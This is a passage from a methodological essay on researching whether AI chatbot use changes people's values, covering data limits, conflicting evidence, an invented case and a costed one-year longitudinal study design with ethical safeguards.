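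The Reddit data have other weaknesses. A first post in a Replika forum may come months after someone starts using the app. The second year also seems to include posts in those forums, where loneliness is a common subject, so some people may have started writing about a feeling they already had. And the posts searched begin in January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic roleplay, so some of the distress may have come from losing a familiar companion.

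The interviews cannot settle these questions because the interviewees were not drawn from the Reddit sample and many used other apps. Yang's interviews and Moore's chat histories covered many of the same people, so researchers can check individual accounts more directly.

### When the sources disagree

Two methods can seem to disagree because they measure different things. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a survey in which 57.51% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. A study of chat logs might find that only 2% of shopping conversations led to a purchase. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations. Someone who had 40 such conversations, each with a 2% chance of a purchase, would have a 55% chance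 of buying at least once (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

Other disagreements are about what an exchange meant. For *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with AI models and privately noted why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. One person's request for help preparing for a trip looked routine, but their notes showed that they were an inexperienced traveller and anxious. They also found the reply generic but never said so in the chat. Leading models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversations, but predicted users' behaviour better when given the notes. The conversations were ten-minute paid tasks, and writing notes may have changed them, but the notes clearly contained information that was missing from the messages.

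Role-play makes the text even less reliable as a record of what someone wants. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated companion chats and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. It kept 47 of the 57 Replika chats but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI.

Even a direct request for a decision can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected what they already wanted. If Ines asked, "Should I turn down the promotion?", a labelling model would probably record that she had handed the decision over to the chatbot. But she might say that she made up her mind because she felt disappointed when the chatbot told her to accept. Her account would be consistent with the log, which proves only that she asked.

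A complete log is usually better evidence for wording, dates and frequency, while the user usually knows more about what she was feeling and what else was happening in her life. Neither source is especially reliable on why her priorities changed, because she may not have noticed the chatbot's influence and the log doesn't show what would have happened without it. A third source can sometimes help. If Ines says she was only letting off steam when she called her parents a burden, a diary entry from the same week about how much she enjoyed seeing them would support her. If no source settles the matter, the researcher should report both accounts.

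### An invented case with four explanations

Ines is an invented person, and so are all the details and numbers in this example. Suppose that in December she ranks independence above family ties and says it was the other way round in January. Her partner left her in February, and by March she was talking with a chatbot most evenings. There are four explanations to consider:

- **AI influence:** the chatbot's replies led her to give more weight to independence.
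- **A life event:** the break-up changed her priorities and also left her with empty evenings to fill.
- **Selective memory:** she already put independence first in January and remembers a change that didn't happen.
- **Ordinary maturing:** like many people her age, she would have grown more independent that year anyway.

Each pair of explanations predicts something different.

| Explanations | Observation that would help separate them |
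|---|---|
| AI influence or life event | Among people who went through similar break-ups, did those who used a chatbot heavily change more than those who hardly used one? |
| AI influence or selective memory | Did she rank family first in January? If not, there was no change for the AI to cause. |
| AI influence or maturing | Did similar people who rarely used a chatbot change just as much? |
| Life event or selective memory | Did her answers change between January and the weeks after the break-up, or stay the same? |
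| Life event or maturing | Did they change suddenly after the break-up, or drift slowly from before it? |
| Selective memory or maturing | Did her answers drift over the year, or stay level while she described a change? |

Timing alone cannot establish AI influence. If the chatbot was the first to describe Sunday lunch as an obligation, that would be a useful lead, but it may have been responding to hints in Ines's messages. If Ines said it first, the chatbot's repeated agreement could still have mattered. Researchers can look for these patterns across a year of chats. Anthropic's search for distorted values could not, because it examined single conversations.

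More than one explanation may also be true. Suppose a study of nurses finds these average shifts towards independence, in points on the questionnaire's six-point scale:

| | Light chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| No break-up | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Break-up | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The nurses with neither a break-up nor heavy use moved 0.1 points, which is a rough estimate of ordinary maturing. On top of that, a break-up alone adds 0.3 and heavy use alone adds 0.1, so nurses with both should move 0.5 if the effects simply add up. They moved 0.8. The extra 0.3 might mean that the chatbot amplified the effect of the break-up, as Pang and colleagues' theory would predict. But the nurses chose how much to use it, and those with the most painful break-ups may have used it most.

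### A feasible one-year study

To make these comparisons, researchers need to measure people's values before heavy use begins. They can't know in advance who will become a heavy user, so they could recruit 600 adults who use chatbots less than once a week and wait to see who does. Those who remained light users would form the comparison group, matched with the heavy users on age, initial values and life events.

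Randomly assigning people would be better in principle, but it could take thousands of participants. Suppose researchers gave a random half of the participants a free subscription, and an extra 20% of that half became heavy users as a result. Even if heavy use shifted values by 0.4 standard deviations, the two halves would differ by only 0.08 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.4). A study would need about 2,450 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

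The costs below are illustrative payments to participants.

| Month | What participants do | Expected number | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | values questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart | 600 | $15 | $9,000 |
| 0 | relative fills in a one-page form | 60 | $10 | $600 |
| 3, 6, 9 | short form on values, life events and AI use | 540, 480, 420 | $5 each time | $7,200 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | event-triggered diary for two weeks | 150 at the start | up to $80 | $12,000 |
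| 12 | final values questionnaire | 360 | $20 | $7,200 |
| 12 | chat history donation | 108 | $25 | $2,700 |
| 13 | interview with the logs open | 40 | $60 | $2,400 |
| 13 | separate interview with a relative | 25 | $40 | $1,000 |

Payments come to $42,100. Salaries would probably cost several times as much, because a researcher would have to read many months of chats for the interviews alone.

Participants would answer the first questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, which should be too short a time for most people's values to change. The differences between the two sets of answers would show how much scores vary by chance. The PVQ-RR has no separate value for family ties, so researchers should add a few choices between family and personal plans. The short forms could ask participants to look over the past month's chat history before estimating how many messages they send a day, as *Safety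 Nudges* (2026) did. Voncken's results suggest that people can report how much they use AI fairly accurately, so the study could classify heavy users even if they never donated a log.

The team should choose the 150 diary keepers at random and use the prompt about important decisions. Comparing them with the other participants would show whether keeping a diary had changed them.

If 60% of participants completed the year and a quarter of those had become heavy users, the study would compare 90 heavy users with 270 others. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a small effect. The 60% is optimistic, since only 37.1% of the Character.AI users in the earlier survey responded a year later. At that rate, the detectable difference would rise to 0.43. Regular contact should help keep people in the study, and the team should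 keep paying those who stop using chatbots, since they may have changed the most. The team should also compare the first answers of people who left and people who stayed.

The team can expect 108 donations if people donate at the same rate as in Delft, where 24 of the 80 people who finished the survey uploaded their history. About 27 of the 108 would come from heavy users. For the 40 interviews, the team could aim for ten people in each of four groups: heavy users who changed, heavy users who didn't, light users who changed, and light users who didn't.

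Researchers should give the final questionnaire before anyone reviews a log, because many of Cheng's participants resolved to change their habits after seeing an analysis of their chats. At the start of the interview, Ines would describe her year from memory. The interviewer would then show her January answers and open the chats from around the decisions recorded in her diary, along with some from randomly chosen dates. The interviewer would ask what each exchange had meant to her before offering any interpretation. Researchers could make a short call two weeks later to check whether she still approved of the change.

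Ines would choose the relative. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports with a form that asked relatives and others how the person's behaviour or emotions changed "after connecting with the AI". That question suits a survey of reported harm, but here it would assume that Ines had changed. Ines's sister should instead say in January what matters most to Ines, then answer the same question at the end without seeing her earlier reply.

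Some participants will be distressed, and the questions may make their distress worse. Researchers should tell participants that nobody reads their diaries in real time and give them crisis contacts from the first day. A clinician should be available during interviews, and trained staff should check donated chats for signs of immediate danger within two working days. Researchers should explain beforehand when they would break confidentiality. Participants should be able to skip painful chats, such as an AI companion's goodbye, without losing payment.

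Voncken avoided linking records because even coded links can identify people in a small sample. This study needs links, so the team should separately store the list that connects names to codes and delete it as soon as the interviews and follow-up calls are over. The team should also make sure that the sister never sees the chats.

### Tracking people and AI as both change

The chatbot may also change during the year. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova et al., 2026) describes a participant in the Day study whose chatbot suddenly forgot everything and switched genders. She felt she had "lost [her] bestie". A researcher who looked only at her mood or her opinion of AI that week could have mistaken a software fault for a change in her. The one-year study should therefore record every known model update alongside participants' life events.

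Phenomenology is a branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in a person's experience. Yun and colleagues argue that applying it to AI means asking "How did it feel?" as well as how well the system performed. They also want researchers to treat each study as an "empirical timestamp", a dated record of how people experienced AI at that point in its development. A report would state what participants thought AI was before the study, whether their ideas changed, how the researchers defined AI, and which generation of AI the cited research had examined. Other teams would then repeat the study every so often.

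The reporting rules would take little effort to follow and would help readers judge old results. Someone whose idea of AI comes from Siri in 2015 may be impressed by a reply that a regular ChatGPT user finds dull. Even with these rules, if a repeat study in 2028 produced different results, researchers would not know whether the models or the people had changed. Yun and colleagues reply that such shifts are part of what they want to study. That is a good answer if the aim is to describe an era, but not if the aim is to find out what the AI contributed.

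Researchers could learn more from the repeats by saving a model with downloadable weights and using it each time. In 2028, they would randomly assign half the participants to the saved model and half to a new one. Any differences between the halves would come from the models. If the team recruited the 2025 and 2028 groups the same way, differences between those who used the saved model in each year would come from the people, including what they had learned to expect from AI.

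Yun and colleagues also call for a study of at least a year, far longer than the month with Day, to see whether people's AI-influenced views of themselves settle or drift into an echo chamber. They describe phenomenological methods as a source of "experiential ground-truth", which is reasonable for how an exchange felt but much less convincing for values, because some participants revised their view of themselves right after reading the AI's explanations. Asking them again a few weeks later, without the explanations in front of them, would show whether the new view had lasted.
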